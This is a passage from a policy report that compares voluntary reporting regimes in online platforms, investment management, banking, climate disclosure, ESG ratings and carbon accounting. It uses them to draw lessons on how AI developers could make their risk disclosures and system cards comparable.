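| YouTube, excluding advertisements | 0.17 | 29.95 |
| X | None | 20.87 |

The two columns should match. Facebook's figures differ by about 7%, but YouTube reported more than 170 times as many actions as appear in the database. X produced one of the best reports and the worst database records, which led Trujillo and colleagues to suggest that separate teams prepared them. Readers should be careful about comparing counts between companies when one company's own two counts can differ this much.

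The templates also require platforms to report how well their automated moderation works. One measure is recall, the share of rule-breaking items that a system catches. X reported 0.99 and Facebook 0.52. YouTube reported 0.0015 for content posted by users, which, taken literally, means its systems caught three rule-breaking items in every 2,000.

Yet YouTube also reported an accuracy of about 99%. The two figures are compatible. Suppose that 10,000 posts in a million break the rules, and that a system catches 15 of them and wrongly flags two harmless posts. The system still classifies about 99% of all posts correctly, because nearly all of them are harmless and it leaves those alone. The scores alone don't show whether YouTube's moderation is much worse than X's or whether YouTube counted missed items differently.

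Platforms had to break down these measures by the EU's 24 official languages, but only four of the eight did. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube gave figures by country instead, and Pinterest gave neither breakdown. Snapchat's reason was that it does not generally track the language of posts. The term "automated" was also a problem. Facebook and Instagram reported extensive automated moderation in their templates but marked no decisions in the database as fully automated.

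Even a legal definition that determines companies' obligations left room for disagreement. The EU applies stricter rules to platforms with at least 45 million monthly active users there. YouTube reported 47 million users in the Netherlands, which has 18 million residents. Its owner, Google, complained that the European Commission had not given precise guidance on how to count users.

By early 2026, the law had therefore produced a common format and some common terms, but many of the metrics still had different meanings. Trujillo and colleagues concluded that the templates had improved the reports' structure more than the consistency of their meaning. These were the first reports under the new system, and later ones may be better. The researchers recommend more precise definitions, controlled exceptions for companies that can't supply data in the required form, and automatic checks before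 publication. Automatic checks could have caught TikTok's use of country codes for seven languages, but the Commission still wouldn't have known what YouTube meant by recall.

### How far these cases apply to AI

The vehicle self-assessments closely resemble the first version of the HAIP questionnaire, which also let companies decide what to put under common headings. But most of the first HAIP organisations have reported again, so they have opportunities to revise their definitions. Vehicle developers apparently never used such opportunities. The extremist-content reports suggest that repeated reporting won't be enough without rules for counting.

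AI companies may find it easier to agree on neutral descriptions than on capability thresholds. For example, a scale of how much an AI agent may do without human approval could spread as the levels of driving automation did. A label such as "Critical" is harder to agree on because it implies that a model is dangerous and may oblige its developer to delay a release.

The most severe AI risks are also harder to measure than road safety. Car companies can count crashes and divide by miles driven, but AI developers can't wait for a series of biological attacks, so they rely on tests whose relationship to real harm is uncertain. A virology test score is more like a disengagement than a crash, because two companies could measure it the same way and still not know how much danger it represents.

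The lesson from crash reports applies almost directly to more common failures, such as leaks of personal data. Lin and colleagues point out that a system with more users may accumulate more failures without being less reliable. A shared AI incident report would therefore need to include a definition of an incident and the amount and type of use. Companies may be reluctant to publish usage figures, but without them readers could mistake the most widely used system for the most dangerous.

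The EU database also suggests a way to test whether companies apply common definitions consistently. Researchers found the discrepancies at YouTube and LinkedIn because the law required two accounts of the same activity. An AI company could similarly give an outside checker a sample of its incident records and its published total. If the checker applied the published definition and reached a very different total, the company and its readers would know that the definition needed revision.

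## When investors demand comparable reports

Pennsylvania got fuller reports from self-driving car developers because the developers wanted the state's stamp of approval and officials could withhold it. Customers and investors have similar power when they can withhold money. A pension fund choosing between ten investment managers can ask all of them for the same figure and drop any that answers in its own terms. A manager may dislike being compared, but it will probably provide the figure to avoid losing the contract.

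In the game between Alder and Birch, readers like this pension fund would impose the penalty that keeps a shared definition stable, but only if they have other companies to choose from and care about what the definition measures. Finance is a good test because investors have taken part in voluntary reporting on investment returns, bank risks and climate change.

### Picking the best account

Investment managers invest money for pension funds, universities and insurers, and attract clients partly by showing past returns. Before the industry had common rules, each manager could choose which returns to show. CFA Institute, the professional association that maintains today's rules, lists the misleading practices that resulted in its *Introduction to the GIPS Standards* (2021). A manager could present its best account as typical, leave out accounts that had closed after doing badly, or report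 only a period when it had done well.

Suppose that a manager runs four accounts with the same strategy.

| Account | Size | Gain or loss this year | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $50 million | $7 million | 14% |
| B | $100 million | $8 million | 8% |
| C | $150 million | $9 million | 6% |
| D (closed at the end of the year) | $100 million | −$2 million | −2% |

The manager could truthfully advertise account A's 14% return. If it left out only account D, whose owner has left, it could report 8% (a gain of $24 million on $300 million). Across all four accounts, it made $22 million on $400 million, or 5.5%. The manager could also report a higher return by choosing which years to include. If it returned −4%, 1%, 11% and 9% in the four previous years, its best two years average 10%, while all five average 4.5%.

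CFA Institute's *Global Investment Performance Standards (GIPS) for Firms* (2019) removes most of this choice. Under these standards, a manager sorts its accounts into composites, which are groups with a similar strategy. Every real, fee-paying account the manager has discretion over must go into at least one composite. The composite's return is an average weighted by account size, which is 5.5% in the example. A manager that adopts the standards must show at least five years of results, if the strategy is that old, and then add a year at a time until it shows ten. Closed accounts stay in the record for the period when they were open. This rule already appeared in an American forerunner, AIMR's *Performance Presentation Standards* (1993).

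Managers still define their own composites, decide what counts as discretion and may leave out accounts too small for the strategy. But they must make information about all their strategies available, so a weak composite is hard to hide.

The industry wrote its first rules partly to avoid government regulation. In 1987, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) considered taking action over the misuse of performance figures. A federation of financial analysts published its own guidelines instead of waiting, as Crystal Detamore-Rodman recounts in a 2007 article for CFA Institute. Clients and their advisers helped develop the guidelines. One co-chair of the committee behind the 1993 version came from General Motors' investment arm, and another member came from Callan Associates, which advises pension funds. A global version followed in 1999 and later replaced the national ones.

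### Why a minority of clients can be enough

Clients can ask about GIPS compliance in the questionnaires they send to managers bidding for a contract. Clients that require compliance can rule out managers who don't comply before comparing returns. CFA Institute's *GIPS Standards Asset Owner Performance Survey Report* (2025) covers 63 pension funds, endowments and other asset owners. When hiring managers for shares, bonds and other assets that are easy to sell, 19% required compliance and another 49% asked about it. For assets that are hard to sell, such as private equity and property, 8% required it and 33% asked.

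A requirement can change a manager's behaviour even if most clients don't impose it. Suppose a manager wins two contracts a year, each worth $1 million in fees, and compliance costs $200,000 a year. If 19% of clients require compliance, the manager loses about $380,000 a year by not complying (0.19 × $2 million), so it complies. If only 8% require it, the manager loses about $160,000, so not complying is cheaper.

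The contract values and costs are invented, but actual uptake follows the same pattern. All of the 25 largest asset managers and 85 of the largest 100 claimed compliance for at least some of their assets at the end of 2023, according to CFA Institute's *GIPS Compliance by the Numbers* (2024). Many managers of private equity and other alternative investments don't comply. In Shashoua (2026), *Global Investment Performance Standards*, a compliance consultant said that these managers won't comply unless clients require it, and that clients don't want to limit whom they can hire. Private assets are also harder to value, so weak demand is probably not the only reason.

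*GIPS and Hedge Funds* found that the minority of hedge funds that complied before 2020 were typically smaller and had less experienced managers, but their past performance was not significantly different from that of other hedge funds. Like the Japanese carmakers that benefited from Consumer Reports, they probably had more to gain from a label that customers trusted.

CFA Institute's survey probably overstates demand. About 31% of respondents, or roughly 20 organisations, claimed to comply with GIPS themselves. Less than a year earlier, CFA Institute had counted only 21 such asset owners in the world, so the survey seems to have attracted unusually keen supporters. CFA Institute's figures also give little support to its conclusion that demand was growing. In its *US Asset Owner Survey Report* (2021), 67% of respondents required or asked about compliance, and almost 30% required it for at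 least some searches. In the later, international survey, the figures were 68% and 19%.

Clients don't have to check a manager's methods themselves. Of the 1,778 organisations that claimed compliance at the end of 2023, 83% had hired an independent verifier. Verifiers test whether a manager's procedures follow the standards across the firm. They don't confirm any particular return, although a manager can pay for a separate examination of one composite. CFA Institute also encourages regulators to consider action against firms that falsely claim compliance, so this voluntary system relies partly on public enforcement.

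### What banks told investors after the crisis

The 2008 financial crisis left investors unsure what risks banks were carrying. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the financial authorities of major economies, asked a private group of banks, investors, analysts and auditors to work out what banks should publish. This Enhanced Disclosure Task Force (EDTF) published a report with seven principles and 32 recommendations in October 2012, according to IAS Plus' *Second EDTF progress report on the implementation of disclosure recommendations* (2014).

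Some of the recommendations address problems that AI reports also have. One is that banks should define their risk terms and measures and publish the main parameters they use. Another is that a bank may keep its own scale for grading borrowers but should show how its grades correspond to those of the credit rating agencies. An AI developer could similarly keep its own capability thresholds and show where each falls on a common scale.

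By their own assessment, banks had fully implemented 34% of the recommendations before these were published. The figure rose to 46% in their reports for 2012, 75% for 2013 and 82% for 2014, according to the Enhanced Disclosure Task Force's *Progress Report on Implementation of Disclosure Recommendations* (2015). The last survey covered 40 large banks, and its results varied considerably by subject and country.

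| Recommendation | All 40 banks | Canada (6) | US (8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise how the bank organises risk management | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Define risk terms and measures | 93% | 100% | 75% |
| Match internal grades for borrowers to credit agencies' ratings | 70% | 100% | 13% |
| Link market risk figures to the balance sheet | 55% | 100% | 38% |

As with AI safety frameworks, companies were most willing to describe how they were organised. They were slower to supply figures that outsiders could compare, partly because the companies had to change their internal systems to produce some of those figures.

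Investors thought less of the banks' disclosures than the banks did. In the Financial Stability Board's *2015 Progress Report on Implementation of the EDTF Principles and Recommendations* (2015), a group of investors and analysts found that fewer than half of the banks gave figures for the risk that the other party to a derivatives contract would fail to pay. When the group made its expectations clearer, some banks lowered their own scores, and the share that claimed to describe their main and emerging risks fully fell from 83% to 75%. The OECD gives AI companies no such feedback when they file a HAIP report.

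Authorities also put pressure on the banks. Canada's banking supervisor told the country's largest banks in 2013 that it expected them to adopt the recommendations, and by 2014 the banks had implemented almost all of the recommendations. American banks made their largest gain, 27 percentage points, in disclosures about capital. A major reason was that they had finished a trial period under new capital rules. This makes it difficult to tell how much of the overall rise was due to investors.

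The FSB disbanded the task force in May 2016. In *Enhanced Disclosure Task Force completes its work* (2016), it explained that another survey was unlikely to find significant increases in disclosure. By then, some similar disclosures were becoming compulsory. The Basel Committee, which writes standards that national authorities turn into rules for banks, had published new disclosure templates in January 2015. One requires banks to explain changes in their risk-weighted assets (assets adjusted for risk). The task force had recommended a similar statement in 2012.

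### From climate frameworks to a common standard

In the 2010s, companies that wanted to report on climate change could choose from several voluntary frameworks. CDP, a non-profit, ran a questionnaire on emissions and climate risks. The Global Reporting Initiative wrote standards for a broad public, while the Sustainability Accounting Standards Board wrote separate standards for each industry, intended for investors. Companies could also combine parts of several frameworks or invent their own format.

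The FSB again turned to a group from the private sector. In 2017 its Task Force on Climate-related Financial Disclosures (TCFD) recommended 11 disclosures for companies in every industry. These include how the board oversees climate risks, which risks the company faces and what targets it has set. The disclosures were meant mainly to help investors judge how climate change could affect a company's finances.

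The recommendations quickly won support. By 2023, 97 of the world's 100 largest companies had endorsed them, reported in line with them or both, according to Norton Rose Fulbright's *TCFD 2023 status report* (2023). But the Financial Stability Board's *2023 TCFD Status Report* (2023) found that only 4% of the companies it reviewed had made all 11 recommended disclosures for 2022, though 58% had made at least five, up from 18% for 2020.

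The more popular items had similar increases. According to ESG Today's *TCFD Report Finds Sharp Increase in Company Disclosure of Climate Risks*, the share of companies disclosing climate risks and opportunities rose from 36% to 62%, those describing board oversight from 39% to 64%, and those disclosing targets from 42% to 66%. The average company made 5.3 disclosures for 2022, up from 3.2 for 2020. But two companies that each make five of the 11 disclosures could have none in common. Even when they disclose the same item, such as emissions, errors in their figures can make comparison unreliable.

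Governments were also acting while these numbers rose. The Financial Stability Board (2023) reported that by October 2023 all its member jurisdictions had requirements, guidance or expectations for climate disclosure, or had taken steps towards them. Some companies were probably preparing for laws they expected, so the figures don't show how far the recommendations would have spread on their own.

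The number of competing standard-setters fell at about the same time. In November 2021 the IFRS Foundation, which oversees the accounting standards of more than 100 countries, announced the International Sustainability Standards Board (ISSB) to write global sustainability standards. The Sustainability Accounting Standards Board had already merged with another organisation, and the combined body joined the foundation in 2022, as did another group that wrote climate standards. CDP and the Global Reporting Initiative remained independent. The ISSB issued its first two standards in June 2023. According to Accounting Today's *As TCFD winds down, more companies are making climate disclosures* (2023), the FSB regarded these standards as the culmination of the TCFD's work and disbanded the task force that year.

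The ISSB cannot make its standards compulsory, so they take effect where governments adopt them. ESG Post's *36 jurisdictions align with ISSB sustainability standards* reported that 36 jurisdictions had adopted the standards or were adopting them by 2025. Of the 17 that the IFRS Foundation had examined in detail, 14 had committed to full adoption. Australia began to phase in compulsory reporting in January 2025 and also requires assurance, a check by someone outside the company. Bolivia plans to apply the standards to all businesses from January 2027.

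Progress was more uneven in 2026. Brazil was due to make reporting compulsory that year for companies registered with its securities regulator, but in June it switched to a "comply or explain" rule, which lets a company opt out if it gives its reasons. New Zealand plans to adapt the climate standard to local law and won't make it compulsory until 2033. The EU has greatly reduced the number of companies that must report on sustainability, and the United States has proposed rescinding its federal climate disclosure rule. One Stop ESG describes these decisions as a "genuine global divergence". A government that adapts the standard may also change its definitions, so two countries can both count as adopters but require slightly different reports.

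### What industry and the authorities each contributed

Each of these systems began with an organised group writing a common text, which companies then decided whether to follow. Companies did not gradually agree on terms by publishing reports and reading one another's. Investment managers had no common standard for presenting returns until the late 1980s, when the SEC was considering action. The FSB initiated both of the later task forces.

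Companies and investors contributed their knowledge to that text. Banks knew which figures their systems could produce, and investors knew which ones they would use. Voluntary reporting also revealed problems before the recommendations became law. For 2022, for example, only 11% of companies disclosed how well their strategies would hold up under different climate scenarios. A regulator making this disclosure compulsory would know to allow more time or provide clearer instructions.

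Authorities gave industry a reason to start reporting and could later require it of companies that would not volunteer. They did not have to invent the definitions and could point to companies that already used them. But a government can change its mind, as Brazil's did, and companies that reported only because they expected a law may then stop.

GIPS is the best evidence for a mainly voluntary route, because nearly all of the largest managers adopted it without a general legal duty. But they had advantages that AI developers lack. Clients pay for investment returns, so they had a strong interest in accurate figures. A return is also a simple quantity, so writing the standard didn't require discovering how to measure something new.

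### Who could demand the same from AI companies

Saeri and colleagues place AI risk disclosure at the start of the path that climate reporting followed. Investors could help it advance, since AI companies received 61% of all venture capital in 2025. But according to the OECD's *Investors matter for the future of trustworthy AI. Are they ready?*, published in October 2026, investors have no common language, disclosure framework or comparable indicators for judging whether an AI company is trustworthy. They may also hesitate to insist on a shared framework, because an investor who asks too much of a sought-after AI company could lose the chance to invest, just as a pension fund could with a popular private equity fund.

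Existing reports often don't give investors enough detail to judge how a company manages its risks. Of the 100 largest companies that Saeri and colleagues examined, 71 reported at least one measure to reduce AI risks. The researchers had planned to match each measure to the risk it addressed, but companies rarely gave enough detail.

On 4 December 2025, the SEC's Investor Advisory Committee, which represents investors' interests in the United States, voted 14 to 2, with two abstentions, to recommend new guidance on AI disclosure (SEC, *Minutes of the Meeting on December 4, 2025*, 2025). The committee called current disclosures "uneven and inconsistent" (Crowell & Moring, *Investor Advisory Committee Recommends SEC Disclosure Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). It cited figures showing that about 60% of companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, regarded AI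 as a material risk, but only 40% provided AI-related disclosures and only 15% disclosed how their boards oversaw AI.

The committee blamed this partly on the lack of a single accepted definition of AI, along with unclear rules and the difficulty of measuring how AI affects a business. It recommended that companies define the term, disclose any board oversight and report the material effects of AI on their operations and customers. It suggested they could write their own definition or use an existing one, such as the one in a 2020 US law. If one bank counted only chatbots and another also counted its fraud-detection software, investors would know why the second reported more AI, but they still couldn't compare the totals.

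The SEC does not have to follow this advice, and its leaders responded coolly. Its chairman, Paul Atkins, urged the agency to "resist the temptation to adopt prescriptive disclosure requirements" for each new development. He argued that investors could rely on existing rules, as Nelson Mullins' *SEC Advisory Committee Joins Public Companies in Seeking AI-Related Disclosure Guidance* reports. Commissioner Hester Peirce questioned whether the SEC should make companies report in the same way when industries use AI so differently. Her objection is reasonable against a single set of metrics but weaker against a requirement that each company explain what it means by "AI".

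Even if the SEC adopted the recommendations, they would address only part of what AI risk reports cover. Shareholders mainly want to know how AI could affect a company's profits. A model's ability to help someone make a biological weapon matters to them if it could lead to lawsuits or delay a release, but most of the harm would fall on people who own no shares. Investor pressure is therefore more likely to produce common terms for business risks than common thresholds for catastrophic ones.

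Business customers also have more reason to compare some risks than others. A hospital has good reason to care about wrong answers and leaks of patient data, and a group of hospitals could require every bidder to measure both in the same way. Hospitals have less reason to spend money on comparing biological weapons tests. They may also have few suppliers to choose from if they need one of the most capable models. Asking whether a supplier has filed a HAIP report is also a much weaker screen than asking about GIPS, because the HAIP framework sets no common rules for measurement.

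Insurers have a more direct interest in precise definitions, because a policy has to specify which events it covers. If several insurers used the same definition of an AI incident, their customers would have a reason to keep records the same way. But insurers can refuse to cover a risk they don't understand. In January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability insurance. A company that wanted cover for generative AI would then have to find an insurer willing to assess the risk, and that insurer could ask for much better information than a public report provides.

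Governments have the broadest interest of any customer because they both buy AI systems and deal with the consequences of an attack. In December 2025 the US Office of Management and Budget told federal agencies that buy large language models to ask suppliers for several documents, including a model, system or data card. This gives developers a commercial reason to publish a card. But the instruction was part of a policy on political neutrality in AI and set no common tests for severe risks, so two suppliers could both satisfy it with cards that define "Critical" differently.

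## The same word with different measurements: company ratings, carbon and bank risk

Two companies can agree on a term and supply the figure investors ask for, but still measure different things. This happens even with workplace safety, where companies have long kept accident records. Kotsantonis and Serafeim (2019), in *Four Things No One Will Tell You About ESG Data*, listed more than 20 ways companies report employee health and safety, and showed that these inconsistencies lead to significantly different results for the same group of companies.

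Suppose two factories, owned by different companies, each log a million hours of work a year. The first records 20 injuries and loses 40 days of work to them. The second records eight injuries and loses 200 days. The second factory is safer by number of injuries, but the first is safer by days lost. Each company could truthfully publish the figure that favors it under the heading "workplace safety".

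If everyone used one measure, readers could compare the figures but might not learn much from them. Shift (2025), a non-profit that works on business and human rights, looked at the safety indicators used by firms that sell data on companies' environmental, social and governance (ESG) conduct. More than half of the indicators track recorded incidents, such as injuries and deaths. Shift warns that such indicators may not predict future safety. A chemical plant, for example, could go years without an injury while its safety valves rust.

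### Why six ratings of one company differ

Investors who don't want to work through such figures can buy ESG ratings from specialist agencies. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared the ratings that six agencies gave the same 924 companies in 2014. The correlation between two agencies' ratings averaged 0.54, where 1 means the ratings rise and fall exactly together and 0 means they show no such pattern. It ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 across pairs of agencies. For credit ratings it is about 0.99, partly because credit agencies agree that they are estimating the chance that a borrower won't repay.

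An ESG rating is roughly a weighted sum. The agency scores a company in several categories, multiplies each score by a weight and adds the results. Berg and colleagues therefore split the difference between two ratings into three parts:

Difference = scope + measurement + weight

The difference between two agencies' ratings of a company has three parts. Scope comes from categories only one agency covers, measurement from scoring the same category with different indicators, and weight from giving the same category different importance. In this invented example, scores are points above the average company.

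| Category | A's score | A's weight | B's score | B's weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workplace safety | 30 | 0.6 | 10 | 0.4 |
| Water use | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Lobbying | 30 | 0.2 | Not covered | None |

Agency A's rating is 24 (0.6 × 30 + 0.2 × 0 + 0.2 × 30) and agency B's is 4 (0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 0). The 20-point difference breaks down as follows, using the average safety weight of 0.5 as the shared weight.

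| Part | Calculation | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Lobbying, which only A covers: 0.2 × 30 | 6 |
| Measurement | Safety scores at the shared weight: 0.5 × (30 − 10) | 10 |
| Weight | Departures from the shared weight: 30 × (0.6 − 0.5) − 10 × (0.4 − 0.5) | 4 |

Berg and colleagues analyzed the disagreement among six agencies' actual ratings. They sorted the agencies' 709 indicators into 64 categories and estimated the weights statistically. On average, measurement accounted for 56% of the disagreement, scope for 38% and weight for 6%. For example, all six agencies covered health and safety, but between them they used 19 different indicators to measure it.

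These shares varied between pairs of raters. Measurement accounted for 79% of the disagreement between Moody's ESG and Refinitiv, which covered similar subjects. It accounted for only 17% of the disagreement between KLD and MSCI, while scope accounted for 81%. MSCI owned KLD, so the two ratings probably relied on similar data.

The 56% figure depends partly on judgment. When Berg and colleagues used broader categories from an existing reporting standard, measurement's share rose to 60%, but under a different statistical method, scope mattered as much as measurement. If they had counted only identical indicators as shared, scope would have explained all of the disagreement, because no two agencies' indicators would have matched. Weight mattered little under both methods, so that finding is more secure.

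Agencies disagreed even about facts that anyone could look up. The correlation between their scores was only 0.59 on whether one person is both chief executive and chair of the board. It was 0.92 on membership of the UN Global Compact, a United Nations initiative which publishes a list of its member companies.

Some of the disagreement followed a pattern in which an agency that scored a company highly in one category tended to score it highly in others. This "rater effect" explained about 15% of the variation in category scores. One possible reason is that an analyst who covers a whole company forms a general opinion of it. Another is that some agencies won't give a good score to a company that leaves the relevant question blank. Outsiders who grade AI developers could have similar habits, so it might be better to assign each subject to one person, who would grade every developer on it.

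These results suggest that AI developers would gain little comparability from agreeing only on which risks matter most.

### When companies publish more, raters disagree more

In *Why is Corporate Virtue in the Eye of The Beholder?*, Christensen, Serafeim and Sikochi (2019) found that ESG raters disagreed more about companies that disclosed more. If raters disagreed mainly because they lacked information, more disclosure should reduce their disagreement, as research on credit ratings and profit forecasts suggests.

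They studied 5,637 companies between 2004 and 2016, each rated by at least two of three large agencies. They measured disagreement as the standard deviation of a company's ratings in each year, which shows how far apart the ratings are. To measure disclosure, they used a score from the data company Bloomberg that reflects how much ESG information a company publishes. Both the ratings and the disclosure score ran up to 100.

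The researchers compared each company with itself over time and controlled for changes in its size, profitability and other characteristics. When disclosure rose by one standard deviation, or 15 points, disagreement rose by 1.41 points on average, about 11% of its mean of 12.32. For a company with two ratings, the gap between them would grow from about 17 points to 19.

One of their examples is the software company Workday, which adopted new reporting guidelines for 2015 and whose sustainability report grew from 54 pages to 98. Thomson Reuters then raised its environmental rating of Workday, MSCI lowered its own and Sustainalytics left its rating unchanged.

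Christensen and colleagues attribute the result to how agencies handle missing information. Agencies tend to fill gaps with similar rules of thumb, such as treating silence on an important subject as a bad sign or giving the company its industry's average score. Once the company publishes figures, each agency has to decide which ones to use and whether they are good. If a company reports only injuries that cause lost working time, all the agencies will probably use that figure. If it also reports deaths and days lost, they can choose different figures.

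Close agreement may therefore mean that raters are making the same guess. Suppose three agencies each give a company that discloses nothing a 50 because that is the industry average. After the company publishes a detailed report, they give it 40, 55 and 70. The spread has grown, but the ratings now contain some information about the company. Researchers who use the spread of results to track convergence need to check that the raters have the same amount of information each time.

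Companies choose how much to disclose, so something else may have caused both the disclosure and the disagreement. Christensen and colleagues addressed this by looking at countries that made ESG disclosure compulsory at different times. Disagreement about the affected companies then rose relative to other companies. But most of these observations came from a few countries, and the researchers urge caution.

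A conference discussant suggested that agencies' different templates might cause the disagreement, according to slides on ECGI's *Why is Corporate Virtue in the Eye of the Beholder?*. This fits the researchers' explanation, because with a longer report, agencies can fill in more fields of their templates from different figures. Christensen and colleagues could not tell how much of the effect came from agencies using different metrics and how much from interpreting the same metric differently, because the agencies do not publish all their metrics.

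The effect came mainly from environmental and social disclosures. The researchers suggest that governance disclosures contributed less because many countries have agreed codes on how to run a company. They expect disclosure to cause less disagreement as analysts develop a similar consensus on other subjects. That may be too hopeful, since Berg and colleagues found that agencies agreed least on governance, with an average correlation of 0.30. Codes may keep new information from adding to disagreement without resolving the disagreement that already exists.

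More detailed system cards could similarly make outside assessments of AI developers diverge for a time. That would be a poor reason to publish less, because the assessors' earlier agreement would have been based partly on guesses. Kotsantonis and Serafeim recommend that companies in each industry agree on a baseline of standard metrics and add their own where their business differs. American electric utilities worked with investors to produce such a template.

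Berg and colleagues also want companies to disclose ESG information in the same way, and regulators to make rating agencies match their data to common categories. But Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) oppose standardising the ratings themselves, because that would entrench an imperfect measure and let companies manipulate it. The equivalent for AI would be to standardise how developers report test results while letting outsiders judge those results differently.

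### A common method for carbon

Carbon emissions should be easier to compare than a company's social conduct, because a tonne of carbon dioxide is the same everywhere. Companies also have a widely accepted method for calculating emissions, the Greenhouse Gas Protocol. The World Resources Institute and the World Business Council for Sustainable Development wrote it when no binding rules existed. It divides emissions into three "scopes", which are unrelated to scope in the analysis of ratings.

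| Scope | What it covers | Example for a laptop maker |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The company's own activities | Gas burned in its factory |
| 2 | Producing the energy it buys | Coal burned to supply its electricity |
| 3 | Everything else along its value chain | Making the parts it buys, and powering its laptops in customers' homes |

Other voluntary systems then spread the method. CDP built its climate questionnaire around the protocol's structure, and thousands of companies have filled it in. The Global Reporting Initiative recommends the protocol for scope 3 emissions. *Harmonizing corporate carbon footprints* (Klaaßen and Stoll, 2021) describes the protocol as the most widely used framework for corporate carbon accounting. As with investment returns, companies adopted a method that an organised group had already written.

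A company can calculate its scope 1 and 2 emissions mostly from its own records, such as fuel and electricity bills. For scope 3, it needs information from suppliers, whose own suppliers also produce emissions, and from customers, who may use its products for years. The protocol splits scope 3 into 15 categories and sets a minimum boundary for each, which is the set of activities the figure must include. But companies judge for themselves which categories are relevant.

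Klaaßen and Stoll compared what 56 large technology companies published in their own reports with what they told CDP in 2019. They looked for three problems with scope 3 emissions reporting.

| Problem | How common it was |
|---|---|
| A lower total in the company's own reports than in its answer to CDP | Half of the companies |
| A figure that left out activities within the minimum boundary | 15% of 380 figures |
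| No figure for a category that appeared relevant | 282 cases, at 47 companies |

Forty-three percent of the companies left out emissions from the use of their products. All the companies together had reported 360 million tonnes of emissions, and Klaaßen and Stoll's corrected estimate was 751 million. The corrections roughly quadrupled the median company's total, but Microsoft, Google and Apple each had a gap of less than 20% between their reported and corrected emissions.

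The corrected total is an estimate and may be too high, because Klaaßen and Stoll filled gaps using the median for similar companies but never lowered a figure above it. They also treated a category as relevant unless the company stated that it had no such emissions. The differences between companies' own reports and their answers to CDP are stronger evidence of inconsistency, because both figures come from the same company.

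Klaaßen and Stoll assumed that figures for scopes 1 and 2 were complete and consistent because companies calculate them mainly from internal data. The assumption is reasonable, but they did not test it, so the study does not show that these figures are reliable. They point out that accounting rules for these emissions also differ between countries.

Comparing only the emissions that are easier to measure can also mislead. Suppose two companies each use computing whose electricity causes 1,000 tonnes of emissions. One runs its own data centre and reports the emissions under scope 2. The other rents computing from a cloud provider, so its emissions fall under scope 3. An investor who looked only at scopes 1 and 2 would think the second company was cleaner.

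Following an additional voluntary standard did not reliably close the gaps. Software companies that reported in line with the Global Reporting Initiative's standards typically left out more emissions than those that did not, while hardware companies that followed the standards typically left out fewer. The groups were small and the data predate the latest climate disclosure standards, but the results give little reason to think that another set of general guidelines would have been enough.

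AI developers also know more about what happens on their own services than elsewhere. A developer can count the dangerous requests it blocks, much as a company can read its electricity meter, but it may have to rely on customers to learn what its model does in their products. Developers could therefore agree fairly quickly on how to count blocked requests and still produce very different estimates of what happens in customers' products.

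### Thirty-two banks and the same borrowers

In 2013, banking regulators published an exercise in which banks estimated the risk of lending to the same borrowers. This tests whether organisations measure things in the same way better than ESG ratings or carbon reports do, because ESG agencies have different ideas of good conduct and each company reports on its own emissions.

Banks must hold capital, mostly shareholders' money that can absorb losses, in proportion to their risk-weighted assets. A loan of €100 million with a risk weight of 50% counts as €50 million. International rules let large banks use their own models to help set these weights. For each borrower, a bank estimates the probability of default and how much of the loan it would then lose. A bank with optimistic models needs less capital and looks safer to investors.

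The Basel Committee's *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP)* (2013) reports that average risk weights ranged from 11% to 62% across 67 banks. Real differences in the kinds of loans banks make explained up to three quarters of the variation in risk weights for loans. To study the rest, the committee gave 32 banks from 13 jurisdictions the same list of borrowers, made up of 46 governments, 77 banks and 1,287 companies. Each bank gave estimates only for borrowers it was already exposed to, and usually had to assume the same type of loan.

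The banks largely agreed on which borrowers were riskier but not on how risky they were. Each bank estimated what share of a loan it would lose if a government defaulted. For many governments, even the middle half of these estimates covered a range 25 to 35 percentage points wide. Suppose two banks each lend a government €1 billion and both put the chance of default at 0.1%. If one expects to lose 20% of the loan in a default and the other expects to lose 50%, their expected losses are €200,000 and €500,000.

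The committee also calculated how much these differences could affect banks' capital ratios. A bank with €10 billion of capital and €100 billion of risk-weighted assets has a ratio of 10%. If using estimates typical of the other banks raised its risk-weighted assets to €125 billion, its ratio would fall to 8%. Differences in method could move the ratios of the most extreme banks by about two percentage points in either direction, but 22 of the 32 banks stayed within one percentage point of 10%.

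Governments and large companies rarely default, so banks had little data on what they would lose. Some relied on expert judgment, and some applied data from medium-sized companies to much larger ones.

The Basel Committee ran similar exercises for trading. Its *Report on the regulatory consistency of risk-weighted assets for market risk* describes one in which 15 banks applied their models to hypothetical portfolios. A second round broadly confirmed the results. The committee found that banks' figures typically varied more for complex trading positions, so agreement on a simple case doesn't guarantee agreement on a harder one.

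### From the test to limits on banks' models

The exercises gave regulators evidence for changing the rules. The committee's 2013 options for loans included clearer guidance, fuller disclosure in standard templates, and minimum or fixed values for some estimates. The committee also used lessons from its trading studies when it proposed new trading rules that October, according to an announcement that beSpacific reposted.

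In December 2017 the committee agreed on stricter limits. A bank's risk-weighted assets may not fall below 72.5% of what standard formulas would give. If those formulas give €100 billion and the bank's own models give €60 billion, it has to use €72.5 billion. The committee also decided that banks should no longer use their own estimates of losses after default for large companies and other banks, though they may still estimate the probability of default.

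### Why a common object is the strongest test

The Basel exercise shows how much it helps when every organisation measures the same thing. In ordinary reports, a low risk weight could mean that a bank had safe borrowers or that its models underestimated risk. When banks assessed the same list of borrowers, the differences came from how they and their supervisors applied the rules.

The test also shows whether banks agree only on how borrowers rank or on the numbers as well. If two banks rank borrowers in the same order, an investor can use either bank's estimates to find the safer borrower. But a rule that depends on a fixed level, such as a minimum amount of capital, requires agreement on the numbers too. Several testers measuring one AI model against a capability threshold would also need to agree on the numbers.

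The 2013 exercise on loans used data from a single date, June 2012, so it could not show whether banks' methods were converging. Repeating the exercise could show this if the comparison accounted for changes in the borrowers and in the information available about them.

Organisations might take unusual care over a test when they know others will compare the results. The Basel Committee reduced this problem by asking about real borrowers, for whom banks already had the estimates they used to calculate their capital. A common test for AI developers would likewise be more informative if the developers followed the procedures they use for their own system cards.

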